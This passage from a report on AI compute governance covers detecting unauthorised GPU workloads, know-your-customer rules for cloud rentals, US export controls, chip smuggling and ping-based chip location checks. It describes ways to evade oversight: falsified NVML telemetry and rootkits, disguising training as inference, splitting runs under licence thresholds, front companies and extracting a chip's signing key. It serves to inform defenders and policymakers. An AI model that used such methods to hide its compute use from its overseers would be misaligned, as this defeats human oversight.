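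The difference is just as large for running a one-terabyte open-weight model, which fits on two servers. Running it on home PCs would take a chain of at least 84, and every token would have to pass through all of them. If each step between PCs took 20 milliseconds, one token would take about 1.7 seconds and a 500-token answer about 14 minutes. The PCs could work on many answers at once, but the delay would make the model almost useless as an interactive agent.

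An intruder with a few servers also has fewer machines to keep running, and servers are normally on all day. However, losing a server matters much more than losing a PC, because an administrator who finds the intruder's job can take away the equivalent of 1,900 PCs at once. A botnet can replace a PC whose owner becomes suspicious.

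## Detecting unauthorised workloads

Most of the evidence that could expose an intruder's job is indirect, because the operator of a large cluster can easily measure how heavily the machines are used but not what they are calculating.

### What the operator can measure

Operators usually get their GPU readings from Nvidia's software. One tool, DCGM Exporter, publishes each GPU's temperature, utilisation, memory use, power draw and errors for the operator's monitoring system to collect, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Network switches count the traffic between servers and out of the building. The scheduler records who started each job, when, and on how many GPUs, and a cloud provider also has each customer's bill.

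Mining, training and inference typically leave different traces:

| Signal | Mining | Training a large model | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU use and power | High and steady | High, with a pattern that repeats at every training step | Rises and falls with the number of requests |
| GPU memory | Often a few gigabytes | Nearly full | The model's weights plus working space |
| Traffic between servers | Almost none | Heavy and regular | None for a small model, heavy for one split across servers |
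| Outgoing traffic | Short, regular messages to a mining service | Little, except when someone copies out a checkpoint | Many small answers |

Temperature mostly follows power. Scheduler records and bills look much the same for all three kinds of work, but they show whose account ordered it. They can also reveal an intruder's preparations. In the ShadowRay 2.0 attacks described earlier, Wiz found that the intruders began with test jobs that made a cluster contact an outside address, which showed that the cluster would also accept their mining program.

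Outgoing traffic can quickly reveal a miner. Many miners join a pool, a service that divides the work among machines and shares the proceeds, and the addresses of public pools are known. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* used traffic to these pools to identify industries with infected machines, and found universities among the most frequent targets. A miner can avoid this check by disguising its traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes one that made its messages look like ordinary web traffic. Its operators also gave up the full administrative control they had gained and posed as ordinary users, because administrator activity is more likely to set off an alarm.

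Readings can be wrong even without an attacker. Nvidia warns that an idle A100 may show 100% use on some systems set up for virtual machines. In its example, the other readings show no running programs, no memory in use and a power draw of 97 watts of a possible 250. An operator who compared these readings would see that the GPU is idle, but an automatic alarm based only on percentage of use would be triggered falsely.

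The monitoring tools can also help intruders. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with more than 12,000 GPUs between them, whose DCGM Exporter was open to the internet without a password. A thief could have looked up which machines had the best chips and which were least busy. Hundreds of the servers also had a flaw that let a stranger crash the exporter by sending it too many requests at once. Operators should therefore investigate missing readings as well as unusual ones.

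### REF3364 and the false readings

In late October 2026, Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, observed intruders mining cryptocurrency on GPUs that they had made to look idle. Elastic calls this activity REF3364. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarises Elastic's reconstruction:

1. The intruders found a Ray job agent, a service that accepts jobs for a cluster, open to the internet. They submitted jobs through it, including some that listed the available GPUs and sent the list to an outside server.
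2. Another job gave them a remote command line. They then added their own login key so that they could come back.
3. After gaining full administrative control, they installed a rootkit, which hides chosen programs, files and connections from the server's own tools. They named it to look like part of the temperature controls and set it to load again whenever the server restarted.
4. They installed an altered version of NVML, the Nvidia library that supplies monitoring tools with their readings.
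5. A control program called SANSAR ran one miner on the CPU and another on the GPUs. It took its orders over Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from.

The altered library reported GPU use as 0% and filtered the list of running programs. It replaced the real temperature with a random value between 36 and 46 °C, and the real power draw with one between 100 and 200 watts. These numbers look believable at a glance, since an idle Nvidia A100 drew 97 watts. They might look less convincing over time, because a real chip's temperature changes gradually and rises with its power draw.

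A second monitoring program on the same server would probably have shown the same false readings if it used the same library. GPU attestation might not have helped either, because the report describes changes to the server's software, not to the GPU's firmware. Once an intruder fully controls a server, the operator needs evidence from equipment the intruder doesn't control.

### Checks from outside the server

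A power meter in the rack is one of the simplest independent checks. Suppose a hijacked server has eight H100s that each draw 500 watts while mining cryptocurrency, but its software reports an average of 150 watts per GPU. The software would report a total of 1.2 kilowatts when the GPUs were using 4 kilowatts, and the meter would show the extra 2.8 kilowatts. It would not show what the GPUs were doing, so the operator would still have to check whether anyone had booked that server.

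Network switches keep their own traffic counts, which malware on a server can't change. These counts would show a supposedly idle server contacting a mining pool or exchanging large amounts of data with its neighbours. They are less useful against a job that stays on one server and sends only a few encrypted messages.

The management controller in each server can measure power without relying on the operating system, and in many servers it can also read the GPUs' temperatures over separate wiring. But an intruder with full control of the server can sometimes send commands to the controller from within the server. The operator should block those commands, or the controller may also give false readings.

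Logs need similar protection. The miner that posed as ordinary users also tampered with the server's logs, and Infosecurity Magazine relays advice to send logs to a separate system where nobody can alter them. This preserves entries made before the break-in, but later entries may still be false.

### Accounting for GPU-hours

An operator can also look for stolen time by adding up where all the GPU-hours went:

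Unexplained GPU-hours = hours installed − hours of approved jobs − hours of downtime

In a fully used cluster, approved jobs and repairs should account for every GPU-hour. Suppose a thief uses 200 GPUs, or 2% of a 10,000-GPU cluster, for 30 days. That is 144,000 of the cluster's 7.2 million GPU-hours, worth $648,000 at $4.50 an hour. If all the other hours were accounted for, the missing 144,000 would be obvious immediately.

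Real clusters have idle time, however. Some GPUs wait for the next job, and others are free but too few for the job at the front of the queue. If 10% of the hours are normally idle, the accounts might look like this:

| | GPU-hours in 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Approved jobs | 6,120,000 | 85% |
| Downtime | 360,000 | 5% |
| Unexplained | 720,000 | 10% |

A thief who uses only GPUs that the scheduler lists as free doesn't change any number in this table, so the unexplained total stays at 720,000 hours. If the thief interferes with approved jobs, the unexplained share may rise to 12%, but an operator whose idle time varies by a few percentage points each month could easily miss that too. Downtime is also hard to predict because hardware fails so often.

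To find the theft, the operator has to measure whether the supposedly idle GPUs are really idle. A meter for the whole building would be too coarse. If an idle GPU draws 100 watts and a working one 500, the 200 stolen GPUs add 80 kilowatts. The power figures from Sastry and colleagues given earlier put the whole cluster at more than 12.5 megawatts, so the theft would add only about 0.6%. But if the stolen GPUs make up 25 whole servers, each server will draw 3.2 kilowatts more than an idle one, which a meter in the rack would clearly show.

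The thief could make this harder by using every GPU for about 29 minutes a day, in the gaps between approved jobs. This also adds up to 2% of the cluster's GPU time. Mining and short inference requests can stop and start this way, but training a large model cannot easily do so.

GPU-hour accounts also miss theft under an approved job. ROME's mining, for example, took place during normal training, and a firewall alert exposed it. An employee can give a private project an innocent name, and an intruder who controls the scheduler may be able to forge an approval. Comparing the scheduler's records with separately kept project budgets would catch some of these cases. Cloud customers can similarly check whether they ordered everything on their bill.

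Even a small theft of computing can be useful if it continues for long enough. At the training speed used earlier, 144,000 H100-hours provide about 2×10^23 FLOP. Two per cent of this cluster could therefore match the computing used to train Covenant-72B in a little over two months, although reaching the AI Act's threshold would take four years.

### Recognising a job by its power draw

Researchers have shown that an observer can often tell training from inference without seeing the program or its data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in an electric current from outside the wire. The researchers took 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200, at 10 million measurements a second. The GPU ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs.

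A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise by the weight update in each step. The probe works without the operator's cooperation, and software like REF3364's altered library can't falsify its measurements.

That accuracy is impressive for a laboratory test, but it would cause problems in a large cluster. If the classifier were wrong about 3% of the time, one round of measurements on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 300 wrong labels, more than the 200 stolen GPUs in the example above. Repeating the measurement would remove random errors, but the classifier would still mislabel a legitimate program that always looks like something else. The test also used one GPU, whereas a meter on a whole server would measure the combined current of eight, which may be harder to interpret.

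Operators can also look for unauthorised workloads using readings collected without slowing the GPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 1,400 labelled records, covering over 100 hours across 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 other jobs. It contrasts this with WAVE, an earlier system that used detailed counters inside the GPU to identify inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy. WAVE's measurements added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. That may be acceptable for occasional inspections, but not for routine monitoring. However, an intruder who controls the software that collects the zero-overhead readings can change them, which is the weakness REF3364 exploited.

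Classifiers identify the kind of work, but not whether it is authorised. They would be most useful where the rules allow only one kind, such as in an inference-only datacenter. They could also help enforce a proposed international agreement that would allow inference but restrict large training runs. They would be less useful in a research cluster where hundreds of people train models, because an unauthorised training job would look normal.

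### Testing a GPU with puzzles

Another approach is to give the GPU a task and time its answer. If the GPU is also running an undisclosed workload, the answer should arrive late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four such tests, designed for situations in which the checker trusts neither the server nor the GPU.

Three of the tests keep the GPU calculating. One uses hash puzzles, which the GPU can solve only by trying many random inputs. Solving times vary a lot, so the checker needs many samples. Another requires a long chain of calculations in a fixed order, which makes the timing much more predictable. The researchers tried both on a T4, a small datacenter GPU, while it also ran language models. A model that used 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the hash puzzle answers more than one that used 2 gigabytes.

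The third test, tried on an H100, uses matrix multiplication. It occupies the circuits that perform most of the computation in AI models, so larger models running at the same time caused longer delays. All three tests have high overhead because they use power and memory continuously and slow down legitimate work.

The remaining test checks what is in the GPU's memory:

1. The checker fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes with random data.
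2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the checker sends a new random number.
3. The GPU has to combine this number with the stored data and return the result. It must read the data in an order that nobody can predict.
4. If another job has pushed the data out into the server's ordinary memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and answers late.

In 550 measurements, accessing data outside the GPU took over 350 milliseconds longer than accessing data inside it, a difference far too large to miss. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the test data out of the GPU, causing a visible delay. The user could avoid the delay by keeping the test data in place, but the model would then run much more slowly.

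This test uses almost no extra power, but it takes up three-quarters of the GPU's memory, so it mainly suits GPUs that are supposed to be idle. It would also miss small jobs, because a mining program or an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 gigabytes would easily fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes.

Monfared and colleagues show that the response times differ, but they don't give an accuracy figure for any of the tests. They leave for later work where to set the threshold and how often it would produce false alarms or miss a hidden job. An operator checking its own idle servers would probably do better with a power meter. The puzzles could be more useful to an outside inspector who can't enter the building, if the owner has to answer them.

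Such an owner might still cheat by having a different type of chip answer the puzzles. To prevent this, the researchers add a check based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models. The check can't tell two H100s apart, however, so an owner could answer the puzzles with a spare, undeclared H100 while the declared one did other work.

### How a user could disguise a job

The easiest way to hide an unauthorised workload is to limit how much of the machine it uses. Oligo Security, which investigated ShadowRay 2.0, found that the attackers kept CPU use to about 60%, gave their programs the names of legitimate services and hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. An alert set at 90% CPU use would not have caught them. The attackers gave up about 40% of the processing power they could have taken, but this mattered little because they weren't paying for it.

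A more skilled user could make training look like inference, for example by changing the order or timing of its calculations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as inference or non-AI work so that its classifier could learn to recognise such disguises.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested four ways of disguising AI training, using 680 further recordings. The researchers trained their detector on some of the disguises and tested it on one it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of the AI training for three of the four disguises, but did less well on the fourth. A determined user would choose the disguise that works best, and could keep trying new ones if the detector were publicly available. The results are therefore encouraging for catching users who haven't studied the detector,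 but much less so for catching a company or government with time to practise.

### Customers' privacy

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to close monitoring. Monfared and colleagues warn that measurements of GPU use must not reveal a model's design, its training data or how a customer's program works. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable did reveal the structure of a neural network. A provider that develops its own models might learn something about a competitor. Monitoring data can also leak, as shown by the 2,000 open servers that Lava found.

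Much of the monitoring described here doesn't threaten customer privacy, because it covers idle GPUs, which have no customer. The operator can measure their power and traffic as closely as it likes. For rented GPUs, providers already keep billing records and basic technical data, which reveal far less than a recording with millions of measurements a second.

Closer measurements could also be made less revealing. The patterns that identified AI work in the H200 recordings were mostly below 20 kilohertz, so a probe could probably take about 40,000 measurements a second instead of 10 million. The device could classify the workload itself, report only "training", "inference" or "other", and delete the recording. Customers would still have to trust whoever built and controlled the device, and the slower measurements might contain clues about a model's design.

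If a rented machine behaves suspiciously, the provider can ask the account's owner whether the job is theirs, using a contact address that the suspected thief can't change. This often settles a case of account theft without anyone reading the customer's files. Asking doesn't help when the customer is the one breaking the law. In that case the provider needs to know who the customer really is.

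## Checks on customers who rent computing power

A company that US law bars from buying advanced AI chips can often rent them in another country. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to prevent this by requiring a provider to find out who its customer really is and who controls that customer. Banks have had similar duties for decades, but the United States began to press foreign datacenters for such checks on a large scale only in November 2026.

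### How barred companies rent chips

Export controls long dealt with goods crossing borders, but an engineer in Shanghai can log in to a server in Malaysia without the chips moving. In 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, advised that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data its customers produce. The Japanese company TIMEWELL quotes another part of the opinion, in which the bureau said that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

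A Chinese company could rent GPUs from a foreign datacenter under its own name, usually without breaking any law. It could also rent through an overseas subsidiary, or through a shell company whose paperwork doesn't show the real owner. Or it could use a reseller, which rents a block of GPUs and sublets them. The datacenter's records may then show only the reseller.

The law has treated purchases more strictly than rentals. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a US licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. It became less clear whether this requirement still applied in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls from the end of the Biden administration. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the Diffusion Rule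 had moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations, so companies could think it had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that the requirement had applied all along, but let datacenters keep using the chips they already had.

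Renting was already common by then. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of datacenter capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it, he said, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

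### INF Tech's GPUs in Indonesia

The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs through a datacenter in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Even if these chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

At the time, a supplier could generally send such chips to a non-Chinese company in Indonesia without a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries to which shipments did need a licence at about 40, and Indonesia joined them only in November 2026. The bureau also did not regard rental as an export, so INF Tech could use chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

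The bureau has since made such deals legally riskier. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's new explanation of the 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for" a Chinese company. The bureau now argues that the requirement always covered chips for a datacenter where a Chinese company would be the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. On that reading, the supplier in Indonesia needed a licence if it was equipping a datacenter mainly for INF Tech, but not if INF Tech was one of several tenants of similar size. The bureau advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement because they had understood it more narrowly.

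Controls on particular countries would not have stopped every deal of this kind. Introl also describes contracts worth $1.2 billion that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell processors through Datasection, a provider in Japan, which is a close American ally.

### What a provider could be asked to do

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers take on four roles in AI regulation. As securers, they would protect the models and data on their machines. As record keepers, they would track how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a developer has filed a legally required report on a training run. As enforcers, they would limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules, and could shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. Airlines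 already do much of this for governments when they check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding.

In practice, a KYC scheme for computing power would work roughly like this:

1. The provider checks the documents of the company and of the person who opens the account. It then follows the ownership upwards to the ultimate parent.
2. It adds up the computing used by all accounts with the same owner and compares the total with a threshold. Customers below the threshold face lighter checks or none.
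3. It keeps records of identities, payments and GPU use, so that investigators can later connect a job with a real person or company.
4. It reports customers above the threshold to the government.
5. It refuses customers who fail the checks and cuts off those who later break the rules.

Working out who owns a customer can be difficult even when nobody is lying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page includes a September 2025 rule about companies on the Entity List, an American blacklist. Any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies would face the same restrictions. A firm in Singapore with one listed shareholder at 30% and another at 25% would count as restricted, although neither controls it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge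 Tech* reports that the suspension was extended to 10 January 2027.

Heim and colleagues would limit the burden by checking only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They would include AI companies that run their own datacenters, which could otherwise escape the rules by calling their computing internal. Their proposal excludes services that only give access to a finished model, so it would not prevent a barred company from using a chatbot.

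In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed part of this scheme in a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers at the frontier too, because an American developer could also build something dangerous.

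The Trump administration first relied on warnings. In May 2025, it said that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

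A formal know-your-customer (KYC) duty followed in January 2026, when the US government agreed to consider sales of H200s to China case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and prevent prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. This makes a Chinese company responsible for keeping computing power from organisations with ties to the Chinese military, among others. The company may have little reason to vet customers carefully, and American inspectors would probably struggle to check whether it had.

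### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts pressure on foreign datacenters through their supply of chips. A supplier needs a US licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a datacenter that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

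A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 TPP, so the threshold equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Renting that many H100s at $4.50 per GPU-hour costs $81,000 a day. INF Tech's 2,300 GPUs would be at least three times the limit.

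The rule counts "linked" datacenters together, so a datacenter can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's GPUs between two of its buildings. Datacenters are linked if they share work as a single pool, even if only software connects them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule also covers indirect access, for example when a company in Singapore rents the GPUs but trains or supplies models for a customer in China.

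It is less clear whether the limit applies to each company separately or to all of them combined. Holland & Knight describe the threshold as computing supplied to restricted "companies", while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to "a company". If the limit is separate for each company, a datacenter could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers without a licence. If it is combined, the second of those customers would put the datacenter over the limit.

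Before shipping chips to a datacenter, a supplier must obtain information about how the datacenter checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the datacenter can't or won't provide enough information, Holland & Knight write that the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then cannot safely ship without a licence, so a datacenter that wants new American chips has a strong reason to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

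The duty continues after delivery, so a datacenter that starts renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company years later needs permission at that point. Datacenters already doing so when the rule came out must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face restrictions on future chip supplies. This deadline applies to datacenters that provide a "significant volume" of computing. The rule doesn't define that phrase here, but A&O Shearman think it probably means the same 12 million TPP.

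Recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose products or posts for each user, are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. It could be hard to police, because the same GPUs can run both kinds of program and a provider normally can't see its customer's code.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the size of the datacenter. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The licence requirement is partly meant to stop buyers from physically moving the chips to China.

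These measures do not ban rental. The bureau will consider licences for datacenters with Chinese customers case by case, but it normally refuses applications to sell China chips more powerful than the H200 class. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission to rent Blackwells abroad than to buy them.

Compared with Heim and colleagues' proposal, the rule concentrates on identifying customers and keeping records. It mostly uses ownership to decide who needs a licence, with little checking of what a customer runs. It also leaves out domestic American customers. Because the licence requirement applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, it apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia either.

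### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close that gap by regulating remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, as it does for physical exports. Cloud companies would have to rethink compliance systems they have built over nearly 20 years on the understanding that renting out computing is not an export.

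Two Republican and two Democratic senators have sponsored a Senate version. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Splitting the work and hiding the customer

A customer who stays just under the November threshold can still carry out large training runs. On 750 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes a little under 13 months, and one the size of Covenant-72B takes less than three weeks.

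A developer can train a model faster by splitting the job across providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and connects them with a low-communication training method such as DiLoCo. The 3,500 GPUs would take 83 days to perform 10^25 FLOP if the distance between sites wasted no computing. If it wasted a third, which is Epoch AI's estimate for eight sites, the run would take about four months and the rent would rise from $31 million to $47 million. The sites might legally count as linked, but none of the five providers would know about the others.

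A government agency could detect this if every provider told it who ultimately owned each large customer and how much computing that customer used. It could then add up the totals across providers. The November rule leaves most of this information with datacenters and their suppliers, so it may never be combined.

Small resellers and peer-to-peer markets, where private owners rent out spare GPUs, are even harder to cover. To exceed the threshold of 750 H100s, a customer would need 94 servers with eight H100s each, and could rent them from 94 different people. An owner who bought a server years ago has no supplier asking who rents it. The marketplace could check identities, but one with lax checks might attract the customers whom others refuse. The threshold also does nothing to prevent fine-tuning or inference on a few rented servers.

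A barred company can defeat the check at its first step by using a stolen identity, paying a local businessman to act as the owner, or taking over the account of a customer who has already passed, as in LLMjacking. These methods work best for small amounts of computing, because any provider should question where a newly formed company gets $81,000 a day to spend on GPUs. However, a provider with idle servers has a financial reason not to ask, and a well-funded front company can produce real registration papers and pay on time.

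Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are likely to stop careless customers and raise costs for the rest. They should work better against large, continuous training runs at one provider than against small or divided jobs, because a customer running a large job has to sign a contract and pay millions of dollars under a name that investigators can trace.

### The industry's case

Honest customers will have to disclose more about their owners, and some will wait longer for GPUs. Datacenter operators that only provide space and electricity for other companies' servers may have no contract with the person using the chips and no access to the machines. Yet even before the new rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that such operators might be liable for restricted users among their tenants or their tenants' own tenants.

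Chipmakers' main objection to earlier controls was that the controls would reduce their sales without much benefit to security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, made this case against the AI Diffusion Rule in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), objecting to worldwide licensing for mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Its *SIA Comments Affiliates Rule* (2025) argued that broad controls imposed by the United States alone could restrict legitimate trade and help foreign competitors.

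The November rule addresses part of this. Its datacenter controls have a size threshold, and a small customer who wants a few servers is far below it. The controls also apply to any foreign cloud that uses the covered chips, so a Chinese customer gains nothing by leaving an American provider in Malaysia for a Malaysian one with the same Nvidia GPUs. The licence requirements for the five named countries, however, apply to small shipments as well. The exemption for American-owned companies helps US cloud providers, but a local competitor has to apply for a licence and may look for another supplier of chips.

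Some supporters of American exports also prefer cloud services to hardware sales for security reasons. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that the government should prioritise US-operated clouds when exporting to countries that are not close allies. One advantage is that a provider can cut off a customer who turns out to be barred, while a seller cannot take back a chip. This advantage of renting over selling depends on the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

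The industry's fear of losing customers is most convincing where a rival cloud needs no American technology. Such a cloud would have no American chip supply to lose, and might advertise that it asks customers fewer questions. Heim and colleagues considered it essential that many countries adopt such checks, because AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. They also warned that foreign governments might hesitate to put their work on American clouds that report on customers. Companies can send the bureau comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

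## Tracking where AI chips are

Checks on customers can't detect a company that runs smuggled chips in its own building. Members of the US Congress therefore want exporters to be able to show where advanced chips are after the sale.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

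- **Universities and research institutes.** Between July 2025 and January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were usually a small part of a much larger contract.
- **Rerouted shipments.** Between 2023 and 2025, traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China* adds that some of the paperwork gave suspiciously round values and left out weights or freight costs.
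- **Companies with hidden owners.** Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, which doesn't prove that the chips went there.

US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The company says it complies with export law.

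The university purchases and rerouted shipments add up to $15.1 million, but some criminal cases are far larger. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that a broker in New York pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. At about $46,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 54,000 GPUs. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of GPU servers to China with paperwork that gave their destinations as Malaysia and Singapore (El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026)).

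The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips are probably spread among many buyers, but if they were all in one place and as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours.

Known cases of smuggling give only a minimum, so any estimate of the total depends on a guess about how much goes undetected. For example, 50,000 chips in known cases would imply a total of 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected, or 500,000 if 90% did. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports an earlier estimate of between tens of thousands and one million chips, and quotes a researcher who put smuggled chips at between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity.

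Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was a "nonfactor" and that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", a figure that excludes undetected smuggling.

A chip's internet address doesn't prove where the chip is. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs at addresses registered in China. Lava warned that the GPUs could be elsewhere, because their owner might be sending the traffic through a server in China. A smuggler can use the same method to make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore.

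### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification is much harder to fool, because it relies on the limited speed at which signals can travel. It works like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
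3. The landmark server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. It repeats the test, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion on the network can only make a reply slower.
5. Other landmark servers do the same. Each one gives a circle that must contain the chip, and the chip is where the circles overlap.

The size of each circle comes from a simple formula, which divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back:

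distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 6 milliseconds later. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip connected by fibre is at most 600 kilometres away. A radio link could approach the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, which no signal can exceed, so the limit for any connection is 900 kilometres. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

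The same reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres away. This often doesn't matter for export controls, which mainly concern whether the chip is in a forbidden country. The test is harder near a border. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the closest point, so a round trip through fibre takes 1.3 milliseconds.

Adding delay can't make a chip seem nearer. If its owner delays a 6-millisecond reply by 10 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance, calculated at fibre speed, grows from 600 to 1,600 kilometres. Routing traffic through a server in Singapore can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be there either, because the signal must still travel about 3,800 kilometres each way, and the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

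Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a chip may respond too slowly to prove its location even when its owner has reported it truthfully. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was an early study of the method. A later document with the same title suggests having landmark servers first ping one another to measure how long ordinary traffic takes to cover known distances. It cites an experiment in Europe that used 80 landmark servers to locate computers to within 100 kilometres.

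These more precise estimates are easier to cheat. Suppose ordinary traffic in some region takes 20 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. A direct private cable, which IAPS warns about, could carry a signal 2,000 kilometres and back in the same time, so a chip 2,000 kilometres away would seem to be only 1,000 kilometres away. A regulator can avoid this problem by relying on the speed of light alone, but then it needs landmark servers close to the datacenters it wants to check.

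An owner who extracts the chip's secret key can defeat the test. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then sign the replies while the chip runs in Shanghai. The chip would appear to be in Singapore, because the test measures the distance to whatever holds the key. As described earlier, owners have plenty of time and privacy for physical attacks on their own chips.

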